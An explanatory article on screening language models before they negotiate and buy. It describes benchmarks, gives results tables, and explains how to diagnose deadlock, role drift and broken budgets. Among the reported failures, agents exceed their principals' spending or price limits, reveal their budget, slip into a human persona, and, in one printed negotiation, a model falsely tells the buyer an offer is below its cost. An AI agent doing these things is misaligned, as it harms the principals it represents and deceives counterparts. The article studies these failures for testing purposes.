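# Screening language models before they negotiate and buy: tests for non-strategic play, deadlock and drift

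## What a screen tests, and for which failures

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now bargain over prices, contract terms and purchases for people and firms. A model needs software that turns its text into actions, such as sending an offer or placing an order, and returns the results to it. The model and software together are called an agent. The person or firm the agent negotiates for is its principal, and the other party, human or machine, is the counterpart.

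By July 2026, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using such agents to negotiate binding terms with their suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Vertice (2026), which sells purchasing software, said in September that its agent had conducted more than 4,000 live negotiations over software contracts. Its customers can leave the agent to work alone or review each round. In October, Walmart opened a gateway that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini complete purchases for shoppers. Customers would be able to cap an agent's spending or approve each transaction, according to The Indian Express's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

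A screen is a set of tests for choosing the model inside each of these agents. The developer or buyer sets the pass marks in advance, tests every candidate model before deployment, and drops the ones that fail. Designing a screen requires knowing what can go wrong in a negotiation, which is hard because many failures still end in a signed deal.

### How an agent negotiation runs

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests price bargaining. Before the first message, the candidate model is told privately whether it is buying or selling and the worst price it may accept. The two sides then take turns. Each turn has a decision (offer, accept or reject), a price if the decision is an offer, and a message in ordinary language. Only the structured decision is binding, whatever the message says. Neither side can accept before the other has made an offer, and neither can take back a concession.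 The negotiation stops after a fixed number of rounds, and if there is no agreement both sides get nothing.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) audits 30 negotiations in which a small Llama model bargained in free text and a program searched the transcript for the word "ACCEPT" on its own line. The program marked three negotiations as failures. The researchers read those three and found that two were real agreements; in one, the model had written the word on the same line as the terms. The true success rate was about 97%, not the recorded 90%. A screen with the same fault could reject a model because of how it formats its acceptances.

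### One price, two limits

Suppose a seller will take no less than 80 for an item, and a buyer will pay no more than 100. These limits are their reservation prices. They usually come from each side's outside option, which is what it gets by walking away. For example, another customer may have already offered the seller 80, and another supplier may charge the buyer 100. A negotiator should not accept a deal worth less to it than its outside option, as the benchmark *PieArena* (2026) explains in its negotiation primer.

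The bargaining range is the set of prices acceptable to both sides, here 80 to 100. If they settle at 92, the seller gets 12 more than its minimum and the buyer pays 8 less than its maximum. These gains add up to 20, which is the surplus. For a price *p*, a seller's minimum *s* and a buyer's maximum *b*, the seller gains *p* − *s* and the buyer gains *b* − *p*. The total is always *b* − *s*, so haggling within the range only changes how the surplus is divided.

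If the seller's minimum rises to 105 and the buyer's maximum stays at 100, the total gain from a deal becomes −5. At a price of 102, the seller loses 3 and the buyer loses 2, while at 105 the buyer bears the whole loss. No price is acceptable to both sides, so the right result is no deal, and any agreement is a false agreement. Zhang and colleagues deliberately include such cases in their test and count an agreement as a failure.

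Each side knows only its own limit, so neither can tell at the outset that the range is empty. Neither needs to know this to act correctly. A buyer does so if it holds to its limit of 100 and leaves when the seller will not come down, even if it never learns why the talks failed.

### Four failures, and the deals that conceal them

The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, is the easiest result to count in a negotiation test but a poor guide to performance. Among the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the leading ones closed almost every feasible deal but differed in how much surplus they kept and how well they obeyed the rules.

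Non-strategic behaviour means making or accepting offers without regard to the counterpart's incentives, information or likely response. Suppose a buyer's agent can pay up to 100 and the seller would accept as little as 80. The seller writes, "The list price is 99, though I do need this out of the warehouse by Friday," and the agent replies, "99 is within my budget, so I accept." The agent has broken no rule and closed a deal, but it ignored a plain hint that the seller was in a hurry and kept only 1 of the 20 available. Zhang and colleagues separate closing deals from getting a good price by calculating the share of surplus a model captures as its deal rate times its average share in the deals that close. With the same limits, a buyer that closes all of 100 negotiations at 98 captures 10% of the surplus, while one that closes only 80 of them at 90 captures 40%.

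The same failure to consider how others will respond can also prevent deals. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had three copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups choosing among four plans. One copy chose which plan to put to the vote, and any single "no" left everyone with a fallback payoff. In one game the fallback paid the groups 41, 42 and 42. The second group's representative asked for a plan paying 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one paying 77, 33 and 71, the second representative voted it down, and the proposer's own group ended with 41. The proposer had been shown all the payoffs and reminded that it needed three yes votes. Over 60 games it offered a plan that benefited everyone only 6 times, compared with about 30 expected from picking at random. When Ali added a count of how many groups each plan would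 benefit, the number rose to 31. That is a large improvement from a count the model could have made itself, but Ali points out that a proposer could achieve it by picking any plan marked "three", without considering how the others would vote.

A deadlock is a negotiation that reaches its round limit with neither an agreement nor an explicit refusal. The seller writes, "I can't go below 94." The buyer's agent replies, "My offer stays at 90." They repeat this until the rounds run out. Both prices lie inside the range that both sides could accept, so they lose a surplus of 20 because they are 4 apart. An explicit refusal would free the principal to try another supplier, but a deadlock keeps the principal waiting until the last round. The deal rate counts both outcomes as "no deal", so if a model has a 95% rate, the other 5% could be either. The rate also doesn't distinguish an agreement in the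 second round from one in the last. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, therefore measures the surplus both before and after subtracting the cost of delay. In the theory it uses as a benchmark, rational parties agree within two rounds whenever there is something to gain.

Drift is a departure from the assigned role, objective or strategy during an interaction or over a series of them. For example, a seller writes, "I could do 95 with delivery included," and the buyer's agent replies, "Great, at 95 we can ship it to you tomorrow," as if it were the seller. Drift is often milder than this. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One agent excused its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into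 a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human on the internet. The agents still reached agreement and the outing took place, so a count of deals would include this one as a success.

Short tests are likely to miss drift. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists losing track of the task over longer contexts as a known weakness of language models. Testers also need a clear assignment to tell whether an agent has departed from it. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, Anthropic ran a book exchange among its staff in September 2026 in which the more cooperative agents sometimes took a less preferred book so that everybody would get one. Whether that is drift or good service depends on what the principal asked for, so testers need those instructions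 in writing before the test starts.

A limit violation is an agreement that breaks a hard constraint, such as a budget or a minimum price. With the buyer's maximum still at 100, the seller writes, "103, and I'll add a year of support." The buyer's agent replies, "That's good value. Deal." If the seller's minimum was 80, they could have agreed on a price within both limits. An agent can also break a limit over several purchases, as when three purchases at 40 each exceed a total budget of 100. Checking for violations takes simple arithmetic, and ordinary software outside the model can do some of it, as Walmart's spending caps do. A cap at 100 would stop the payment of 103, but it wouldn't stop an agent from paying 99 every time.

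False agreements and limit violations overlap. When no terms satisfy both sides' limits, any deal breaks at least one of those limits. If the counterpart is a program that never breaks its own limit, the candidate model must have broken its limit.

### Why fixing one error feeds another

In 70 of 100 hypothetical test negotiations, the seller's minimum is 80 and the buyer's maximum is 100. In the other 30, the seller's minimum is 105, so there should be no deal. A model that never walks away closes all 100 and looks flawless on deal rate alone, despite making 30 bad deals. Instructing it to walk away more readily will reduce the bad deals but probably lose some of the good ones too. Even a model with the correct deal rate of 70% may have closed 50 good deals and 20 bad ones. A screen therefore has to count missed good deals and accepted bad deals separately, using cases where the tester knows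 whether there should be a deal.

The principal has to decide how many missed deals and how many false agreements to tolerate. In the example, a missed deal costs the buyer up to 20, while a false agreement at 105 costs it 5, so a buyer who cared only about average profit would accept a fair number of bad deals to avoid missing good ones. A public body with a legal spending limit could not do that. Deadlock involves a similar trade-off. The obvious cure is to instruct the model to close the deal, but a model that takes the instruction too literally will give in to close it.

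### Screens, benchmarks and monitoring

A benchmark ranks many models on a common set of tasks, while a screen tests whether one model is good enough for one job, so every candidate can fail a screen, including the top-ranked one. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials. A ranking by average score mostly rewards capability, but a firm about to let a model spend its money should care at least as much about the bad runs, so a screen also has to measure reliability.

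Passing a screen shows little about a model beyond the skills it tests. Ali's study used a small screen of this kind. To enter the voting experiments, a model had to get at least 23 of 24 decisions right and reject all six losing offers on which its vote was decisive. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 22 and was excluded. The 80-billion-parameter model passed, but as proposer it repeatedly put forward plans that another party was bound to veto. The screen had tested whether the model could recognise what was good for its own group, while proposing also required it to work out what the others would accept.

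Monitoring tracks the agent's real deals after launch. It can pick up problems that no tester thought of, but it can miss a poor price. In the bargaining example, a buyer who closes a live purchase at 98 does not find out that the seller would have taken 80. Project Deal suggests that the principals will not notice either. In two of its parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave some participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the even point. A company that relies on complaints may therefore not learn of such losses for a long time. In a test, the evaluator sets both reservation prices and can see how much better a price the model could have got.

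The early benchmarks are dated, but their problems are instructive. In 2023 Akata and colleagues, and separately Brookins and DeBacker, had language models play simple strategic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In 2024 Davidson and colleagues built a two-party negotiation test with adjustable difficulty, Bianchi and colleagues released NegotiationArena, and Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted a teaching exercise in which six parties negotiate five issues in a building project. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran the six-party test on a wider set of models and found that the models' ranking depended on the version of the game. On the original, Qwen2.5-72B reached an acceptable final deal in 85% of runs and Mistral-Small in 80%. On another version, Mistral-Small succeeded in 40% of runs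 and Qwen in 30%. On a third, Qwen succeeded in 80% and Mistral-Small in none.

The wording of the instructions mattered just as much for some models. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues removed the prompt's step about the other parties' preferences, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 60% to 5%, while Qwen's stayed at 90%. When they removed three other steps as well, GPT-4o mini's score went back up to 65%. They also found that most of the apparent leaks of confidential information in their runs occurred because a model left out the expected formatting tags and the test software then published the model's private notes. These results come from one benchmark and models that are now old. Each score also rests on 20 negotiations, so the five-point gap between Qwen and Mistral-Small on the original game amounts to one deal.

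## Haggling over 100 products: deadlock and broken budgets

A 2025 experiment tested for limit violations, deadlock and weak bargaining by having nine language models haggle over 100 real products. Five came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), two from DeepSeek (R1 and V3) and two from Alibaba (the small Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B). All nine are old now, but the design is still useful because it changes only the buyer's budget while keeping the product and the seller's cost fixed.

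The buyer's agent receives a description of the product, its retail price and a maximum budget. The seller's agent also receives the wholesale price, which is its cost and is hidden from the buyer, and an instruction never to sell below it. The buyer opens, and the two bargain in ordinary language for up to 30 rounds. Unlike agents in TERMS-Bench, they don't submit a structured price and decision, so two further language-model calls read the conversation. A judge model labels the buyer's latest message as an acceptance, a rejection or a continuation. The other call extracts a price from the seller's latest message, which becomes the deal price if the buyer accepts.

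### Five budgets for the same product

One of the products is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale price of $21,596. Its five budgets are as follows.

| Budget level | Budget for the Camry | Prices both sides can accept | Failure it provokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times retail | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 | Paying more than the retail price |
| Retail | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 | Taking the first affordable price |
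| Midway between retail and cost | $24,296 | $21,596 to $24,296 | Breaking the budget when a good deal exists |
| Cost | $21,596 | $21,596 only | Either side slipping past its limit |
| 0.8 times cost | $17,277 | None | Closing any deal at all, or never leaving |

The lowest budget is the most revealing because it leaves the buyer $4,319 short of the seller's minimum. Every deal is therefore a false agreement with a combined loss of $4,319, and the buyer should say it can't afford the car and leave. With a budget equal to cost, a deal is possible but would earn the seller nothing, so a buyer that fails to get one hasn't made a mistake.

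The retail prices are real, but the wholesale prices are estimates. The researchers asked a language model to act as a procurement expert and estimate each one from the retail price and the specifications. The Camry's is exactly 80% of retail, which looks more like a rule of thumb than Toyota's actual wholesale price. The tester can still tell which deals are bad, because the test treats the wholesale price in the seller's prompt as the seller's true minimum. But the estimates determine how wide each bargaining range is, so the failure rates may not carry over to a trade with much thinner or fatter margins.

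### Broken budgets

Two rates measure limit violations. The out-of-budget rate is the share of all negotiations that end with the buyer paying more than its budget, and the out-of-wholesale rate is the share that end with the seller accepting less than its cost.

| Model | Out-of-budget rate, as buyer (%) | Out-of-wholesale rate, as seller (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
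| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

These averages understate the problem at tighter budgets, because they include budgets at the retail level or above, where no buyer overspent. Every buyer would have passed a screen that used only those budgets. If the five levels were equally common, Qwen2.5-7B's 11.76% means that it overspent in nearly 20% of negotiations at the other three. Sellers also sold below cost most often when the buyer had little money. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of negotiations at the lowest budget, and even o4-mini, which never sold at a loss at the other four levels, occasionally did at that one.

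The models also rank differently in the two columns. GPT-4o-mini ranked first for reliability as a buyer but sixth as a seller, while o4-mini ranked first as a seller but sixth as a buyer. A firm that wants one model for both jobs has to screen it in each role.

Each buyer's rate also depends partly on the sellers it met. At the lowest budget, a buyer can accept a price within its limit only if the seller gives in. A scripted counterpart that never breaks its own limit removes this ambiguity.

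The smallest overspending rates are somewhat suspect because a language model extracted the prices. Suppose the seller writes, "I can do $22,900," and a buyer with a budget of $22,000 replies, "I'll take it at $21,000." If the judge model labels that an acceptance, the recorded price is $22,900, because the extraction prompt includes only the seller's message. The buyer then appears to have overspent. Such errors are unlikely to explain Qwen2.5-7B's result, but one in every 200 negotiations would more than account for GPT-4o-mini's 0.36%.

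### What a generous budget does

When they had plenty to spend, many buyer models accepted the seller's price as soon as it fell below their budget, a pattern called early settlement. The researchers measured this with the price reduction rate, the discount as a share of the retail price. The average rate across models differed by almost nine percentage points between the budgets with the largest and smallest discounts, or about $2,400 on the Camry.

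Part of that gap may be arithmetic. A buyer with $21,596 can stay within its budget on a $26,995 car only if it gets at least 20% off, however badly it bargains. The top two budgets give a cleaner comparison. A shopper who can already afford the retail price has no reason to pay more because it has another $5,399, so the price should hardly change. A tester can run the same purchase at both budgets and compare the prices paid.

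Some buyers even paid more than the retail price. The overpayment rate is the share of completed deals in which this happened. Overpayment occurred mostly at high budgets, and only the two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini avoided it. In the conversations the researchers read, it often began with the seller asking early how much the buyer could spend. The buyer told it, the seller moved its price towards that figure, and the buyer accepted without objecting. On the Camry, a deal at $30,000 would be $3,005 above retail but still within the $32,394 budget.

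The researchers say they told the buyers not to disclose their budget unless strictly necessary. But in the buyer prompt printed in their appendix, they forbid revealing "your internal thoughts or strategy" and don't mention disclosing the budget. Some of the disclosure may therefore come from the vague wording. A developer can easily check this by adding an explicit ban on disclosing the budget and having the seller ask again.

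Poor bargaining cost the sellers more than the buyers. The researchers used negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as a baseline, then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or one of the Qwen models. The weaker buyers paid up to about 2% more, while the weaker sellers took in 9.5% less on average, and GPT-3.5 took in 14.13% less. The effect on profit is far larger. On a product with the Camry's 20% margin, the baseline discount of 6.11% leaves the seller a profit of about 14% of the retail price, while GPT-3.5's average discount of 17.35% leaves it less than 3%.

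### Why the buyer doesn't leave

The deadlock rate is the share of negotiations that end in deadlock at round 30. The researchers checked the transcripts by hand and found that the buyer's behaviour caused most deadlocks. The seller names its lowest price and calls it final, but the buyer can't afford it, or wants it lower, and asks for another reduction. They repeat this exchange until the rounds run out. This happened most with weaker buyers on low budgets, and Qwen2.5-7B was especially prone to it.

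At the lowest budget, these buyers at least avoided a bad deal. They would get full marks on a test that checks only for false agreements. A buyer that left in round three would get the same score without the cost of 27 more rounds of model calls.

The set-up made deadlock more likely in a few ways. The printed buyer prompt asks for the lowest possible price and doesn't mention the 30-round limit or any penalty for delay, so it gives the buyer no reason to stop asking. The judge model checks only whether the buyer has accepted or rejected, so a seller can't end the talks, however firmly it refuses. The difference between rejecting and continuing is also unclear. The prompt tells a buyer facing an unaffordable price to reject it and say that it can't afford it, but a buyer that writes "I can't afford that, could you do $17,000?" has arguably both rejected the price and continued negotiating.

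The researchers used one prompt and deliberately barely tuned it, because they wanted to see how the models behave without much help. That aim is reasonable, but the results don't show how many deadlocks would have been prevented by adding a sentence such as "If the seller's final price is above your budget, end the negotiation." A developer screening a model for a real job should test the prompt they intend to deploy and, if deadlock appears, try adding that sentence before rejecting the model. The retest has to include budgets at which a deal is possible, to check whether the buyer now leaves too early.

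### The same faults in newer models

Models that bargained better in the 2025 experiment also tended to fail less. Across six of the models, the correlation between a combined bargaining score and a combined index of the failures was −0.67. With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so this is weak support for choosing a model by its general ability and skipping the tests.

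More recent models still make some of these mistakes. In *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues had ten models bargain over a single item, each against a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off than no deal in 8 of 90 negotiations when each side knew only its own limit. It did so in 5 of 90 when both sides also knew that a profitable price existed, and in none of 90 when they could see each other's limits. A check in the software blocked all 13 attempts.

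In 11 of the 13, the model concluded in its written reasoning that it should reject the offer. In one, the item was worth 41.4 to the buyer and the seller asked for 55. The buyer accepted. In its private reasoning, it first called the deal profitable, then calculated that it would lose 13.6 and concluded that it should reject. The model seems to have settled on its action before finishing the calculation. Erdogan and colleagues requested low reasoning effort in all their main runs, so a higher setting might remove the error, though it would take more time and money. Their test was also easier than the lowest budget on the Camry, because they left out every case in which no profitable deal was possible.

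In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (October 2026), Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues had five agents negotiate over projects with five issues each. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent was secretly trying to prevent any agreement. Each agent had a minimum score below which it should vote no. Turning off reasoning in GPT-5.4-Mini raised the agreement rate slightly, from 95.5% to 99.5% of games, but it also raised the share of agreements in which a party accepted less than its minimum, from 14.7% to 67.8%.

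That treats the second pair of figures as shares of the agreements, since they don't correspond to whole numbers of games on any other reading. On that reading, the version without reasoning reached 64 sound agreements in 200 games, and the version with reasoning reached 163. Grok-4.1-Fast shows a weaker form of the same pattern. Turning reasoning on cut its agreement rate from 66.5% to 41.5% but raised its sound agreements from 72 to 83. Sarker and colleagues conclude that below-threshold acceptances inflate agreement rates, and they focused their main analysis on models that respected their minimums. A screening result applies only to the reasoning setting tested, so a model that passes with reasoning on may still fail in a cheaper deployment with it off.

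### When the output is the problem

A language model can fail a negotiation because its output is invalid, however well it bargains. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated freight rates in a tournament as shippers, who pay, or carriers, who get paid. On each turn, a model had to output an action (offer, accept or reject) and an amount, which had to be empty unless the action was an offer. If the output was invalid, the model got two more tries, and it forfeited the negotiation if both failed.

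A small model, deepseek-r1:7b, once forfeited while trying to accept. It output "accept" with the amount $3,022.19 filled in, three times. A person reading the log can see roughly what it meant, as with the small Llama model's misplaced "ACCEPT". Such errors were common. Llama 3.1 8B produced a valid output on the first try in 88% of calls, but Llama 3.2 1B did so in only 32% as carrier and 26% as shipper.

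The much larger deepseek-r1:70b failed because it was too slow. Its calls averaged about 92 seconds against a limit of 90, and as a carrier it completed a deal on only one of 40 simulated days. The researchers blame their hardware, a single graphics card too small to hold the model, and think a bigger machine or a longer limit could change the result. These were old models running locally, so their error rates can't be used to predict those of current commercial models, but the scoring problem they exposed applies to any model.

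A forfeit scored zero, while a carrier that closed a deal below the route's reference price scored a loss. Llama 3.1 8B closed a deal every day and lost an average of $113 a day. The 70B model rarely answered in time, so it averaged a loss of only 40 cents and came second of the nine language models. It also scored significantly better than the tournament's weakest rule-based program, which closed deals every day and lost money on them. A screen that averages profits should therefore report forfeits separately and require a minimum rate of valid output before comparing prices.

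### Finding the cause in the log

Three buyers fail to buy the Camry. One haggles for 30 rounds over a price it can't afford, another forfeits because it filled in a field incorrectly, and the third says the car is beyond its budget and leaves, which is the only correct behavior of the three. To distinguish fixation, invalid output and correct refusal, the log must include both sides' limits and every offer, each raw output before any software corrects or blocks it, error messages, and response times.

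The tester should check the last output first. If it broke the format or arrived too late, the cause is invalid output, and the tester can fix the format or the time limit and rerun the case before looking at the prices. A model that keeps failing on the software it will use in production should fail the screen, however well it might have bargained. The tester should also record blocked acceptances in a separate column. When the safeguard stopped Sonnet's 13 attempts to accept, both sides scored zero, the same as after an actual refusal, so the tester couldn't have identified them from the final results alone.

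If the outputs were valid and one side explicitly refused, the tester compares the buyer's budget with the seller's cost. With a cost of $21,596, refusal was correct on a budget of $17,277 but lost a possible deal on a budget of $24,296. When a deal was lost, the tester can see from the offers which side was unreasonable. The freight logs couldn't support this check because they recorded only the language model's own actions. In one negotiation, Qwen2.5-72B raised its offer from $2,800 to $2,975 over five turns, and the talks ended in a rejection. Without the other side's offers, nobody can tell from the log how close the two were.

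The remaining cases are valid conversations that ran out of rounds. The sign of fixation is a seller that repeats the same final price, above the buyer's limit, while the buyer keeps asking for less. A simple measure is the number of rounds after the seller first names that price. A buyer that hears it in round 6 and is still asking in round 30 has wasted 24 rounds. If both prices were still moving towards each other at the end, the outcome is still a deadlock, but the agents were too slow or had too few rounds. Telling the buyer to walk away sooner would then make things worse.

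One or two more requests after a "final" price shouldn't count against a buyer, because the price may be a bluff. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues printed, Sonnet was selling an item that had cost it 22.4. It rejected an offer of 25 from the buyer, GPT-5.1, with the false claim that this was below cost. GPT-5.1 estimated that the cost was probably above 25 and raised its offer to 26, close to its own limit of 26.6. Sonnet rejected that too, with the same false claim, and gave up a profit of 3.6.

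## A scripted counterpart that shows why a model bargains badly

Suppose a candidate model with a limit of 100 pays 95 for something the seller would have sold for 80. It may have bargained badly, or it may have met a very stubborn seller. If the seller is another language model, the tester can't tell which, because nobody knows how that model would have answered a lower offer. Rerunning the negotiation doesn't show which either, since both sides may behave differently the second time.

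TERMS-Bench, the test in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the second model with a program whose rules are public. The tester knows the program's limit and how it reacts to every offer, and can therefore calculate what a better bargainer would have earned against it.

### How the script bargains

Before each negotiation, the program draws three traits for the counterpart and hides them from the candidate: its reservation price, its urgency (from 0 to 1), and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

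In a market where prices run from 0 to 100, a neutral seller with a minimum of 40 and an urgency of 0.5 opens at a random price roughly 17% to 68% of the way from its minimum to the top of the scale. Urgent and conciliatory sellers start lower. The randomness stops the candidate from working out the minimum from the opening price.

When the buyer makes an offer, the program first decides whether to accept. This seller never takes less than 40. Above that, its chance of accepting rises with the price, the seller's urgency and the number of rounds played. In round 3 of 10, the formula gives a 55% chance of accepting 50 and a 75% chance of accepting 65. A conciliatory seller is more likely to accept an offer from a buyer that has held firm, while an aggressive seller is less likely to accept one from a buyer that concedes very little or concedes quickly.

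If the seller doesn't accept, it may walk away, but only from round 5 onwards and only if the current offer is below its minimum. If the offer is 30, the chance of leaving is 18% in round 5 and 50% in round 10.

Otherwise it names a new price that closes part of the gap between its last price and its minimum. This seller normally closes 26% of the gap, so it moves from 80 to about 69.6 and then to about 61.9, plus or minus random noise. If the buyer has been raising its offers by 10 a round, the seller closes only 21%. An aggressive seller in the harshest setting would stop conceding.

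The program sets the decision and the price before GPT-5.2, a language model, writes anything. The program also picks a tone (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (ready to concede, holding or pressing), and GPT-5.2 writes a short message to match.

### 1,800 negotiations per model

The cases fall into three groups, which Zhang and colleagues call regimes. In the overlap regime, the buyer's maximum exceeds the seller's minimum, which leaves a range to bargain over. The urgency-shift regime has the same ranges but a more hurried counterpart, whose hurry a good bargainer could exploit. In the no-deal regime, the seller's minimum exceeds the buyer's maximum.

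The counterpart also comes in six families, which share the same formulas but use different settings.

| Family | Reaction to the candidate's recent offers | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mild | Reflect its stance |
| Taciturn | Mild | Neutral and uninformative |
| Expressive | Strong | Reflect its stance |
| Strategic | Strong | Neutral and uninformative |
| Stochastic | Moderate, with very noisy prices | Only weakly related to its stance |
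| Adversarial | Very strong, with an aggressive stance 80% of the time | Always negative and pressing |

Candid and Taciturn follow the same price rules, so a model that does worse against Taciturn than against Candid was presumably relying on the messages. A model that does worse against Expressive than against Candid has trouble with an opponent that adapts to it.

Each combination of regime and family has 100 cases, which makes 1,800 per model. The candidate buys in half the cases and sells in the rest, and each side opens equally often. A deal is possible in 1,200 of the cases. Every model faced the same cases once, at its highest reasoning setting.

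### Surplus efficiency

The main score is surplus efficiency, the average share of the available surplus that the candidate keeps. For each case where a deal is possible, the tester divides the candidate's gain by the width of the bargaining range and counts a missed deal as zero.

Suppose a model plays four such cases, with ranges 20, 10, 40 and 30 wide. It gains 12, 8 and 10 in the first three and fails to close the fourth, so its shares are 0.6, 0.8, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.4125. This average equals the fraction of deals closed, 0.75, times the average share in the closed deals, 0.55. A developer can use these two numbers to see whether a low score comes from missed deals or poor prices.

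In the example, the model gained 30 of the 100 available, so its surplus efficiency was 30%. This measure gives every negotiation equal weight, however much money is at stake. Zhang and colleagues also have a version that adds up profits in dollars. Over 192 simulated purchases, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and the best fixed rule earned $48,776. The model missed 29% of the possible profit, compared with 50% for the rule.

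These fixed rules are the test's baselines, so a language model that can't beat them isn't improving the price. Each rule ignores everything the counterpart writes and, with each offer, concedes 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit.

### Nearly every deal closed, at very different prices

| Model or rule | Feasible deals closed (%) | Share of surplus in closed deals | Surplus efficiency | No-deal cases it left itself (%) |
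|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3 | 0.699 | 0.694 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1 | 0.721 | 0.686 | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2 | 0.672 | 0.660 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8 | 0.641 | 0.640 | 8.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.7 | 0.641 | 0.639 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5 | 0.633 | 0.618 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 0.611 | 0.606 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2 | 0.614 | 0.604 | 15.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1 | 0.606 | 0.601 | 44.3 |
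| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1 | 0.614 | 0.597 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 0.535 | 0.531 | 18.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2 | 0.363 | 0.189 | 100 |
| Fixed rule, 30% | 99.9 | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0 |
| Fixed rule, 10% | 94.5 | 0.307 | 0.290 | 0 |
| Fixed rule, 1% | 92.2 | 0.296 | 0.273 | 0 |

Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of the feasible deals, so the deal rate hardly separates them. Surplus efficiency does, ranging from 0.189 to 0.694. The margin of error is about 0.015, so the top two are tied but clearly ahead of GPT-5.5. Doubao closed more deals than any other model but finished second to last on surplus efficiency.

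GPT-4o-mini did worse than all three rules. In one case, its minimum selling price was 30.9 and the buyer could pay up to 51.6, but the model asked for 90, received one counter-offer and refused. The other 12 models beat every rule. Stubbornness alone doesn't explain their lead, since the 1% rule barely concedes and did worst of the three. That rule closed nearly all its deals by eventually accepting the counterpart's price, while in about four-fifths of Claude Opus 4.7's deals the counterpart accepted the model's price.

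Testers should calculate scores from the logs rather than judge by how the conversation reads. Zhang and colleagues print a negotiation in which GPT-5.4, as a seller with a minimum price of 17.8, politely lowered its price from 55 and sold at 29.72. They present this as weak bargaining, with a share of the surplus of about zero. But the buyer's maximum was 29.7, so by their formula GPT-5.4 captured the entire surplus.

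There appear to be no published TERMS-Bench scores for models released after the paper came out in May 2026, so a developer has to run the test on current candidates, with a separate set of negotiations for each.

### Who ends a hopeless negotiation

Qwen made the only false agreement across all the no-deal cases. This is a much better result than the broken budgets in the haggling experiment, but this test makes the right answer easier to reach. On every turn, the software tells the candidate what it would gain or lose by accepting the current price. Claude Sonnet 5 did that subtraction too late when it tried to buy at a loss. A firm whose own software doesn't supply this number shouldn't expect the same result.

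TERMS-Bench also records when a candidate makes or accepts an offer beyond its own limit. Qwen did this in 2.06% of its negotiations, Grok in 1.5%, GLM in 1.33% and DeepSeek in 0.61%. The breakdown by regime shows that this happened only in no-deal cases, where the rates are three times as high. Qwen went past its limit in 37 of 600 such cases. Only one of the 37 became a deal, because the offer also had to reach the counterpart's limit. A real supplier with a slightly lower minimum would have accepted more of them.

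Few of the models chose to leave negotiations where no deal was possible. Claude Opus 4.6 ended only 5.7% of them itself, and the script walked away first in nearly all the rest. The test therefore recorded almost no deadlocks, but it doesn't show whether the model would have kept haggling indefinitely with a counterpart that stayed. A tester can check this by switching off the script's walk-away rule and rerunning these cases. GPT-4o-mini left every no-deal negotiation, but it also refused 48% of the deals it should have made.

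### Rankings that change with the job

Twelve of the 13 models kept more of the surplus when selling than when buying. The difference was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about 0.72 as a seller and 0.60 as a buyer. It ranked third overall but sixth as a buyer, behind Gemma, Gemini and DeepSeek, among others. GLM was the best buyer, scoring about 0.67 to Claude Opus 4.6's 0.65, and it closed every feasible purchase. A purchasing department that chose a model by overall ranking would overlook these differences in buying performance.

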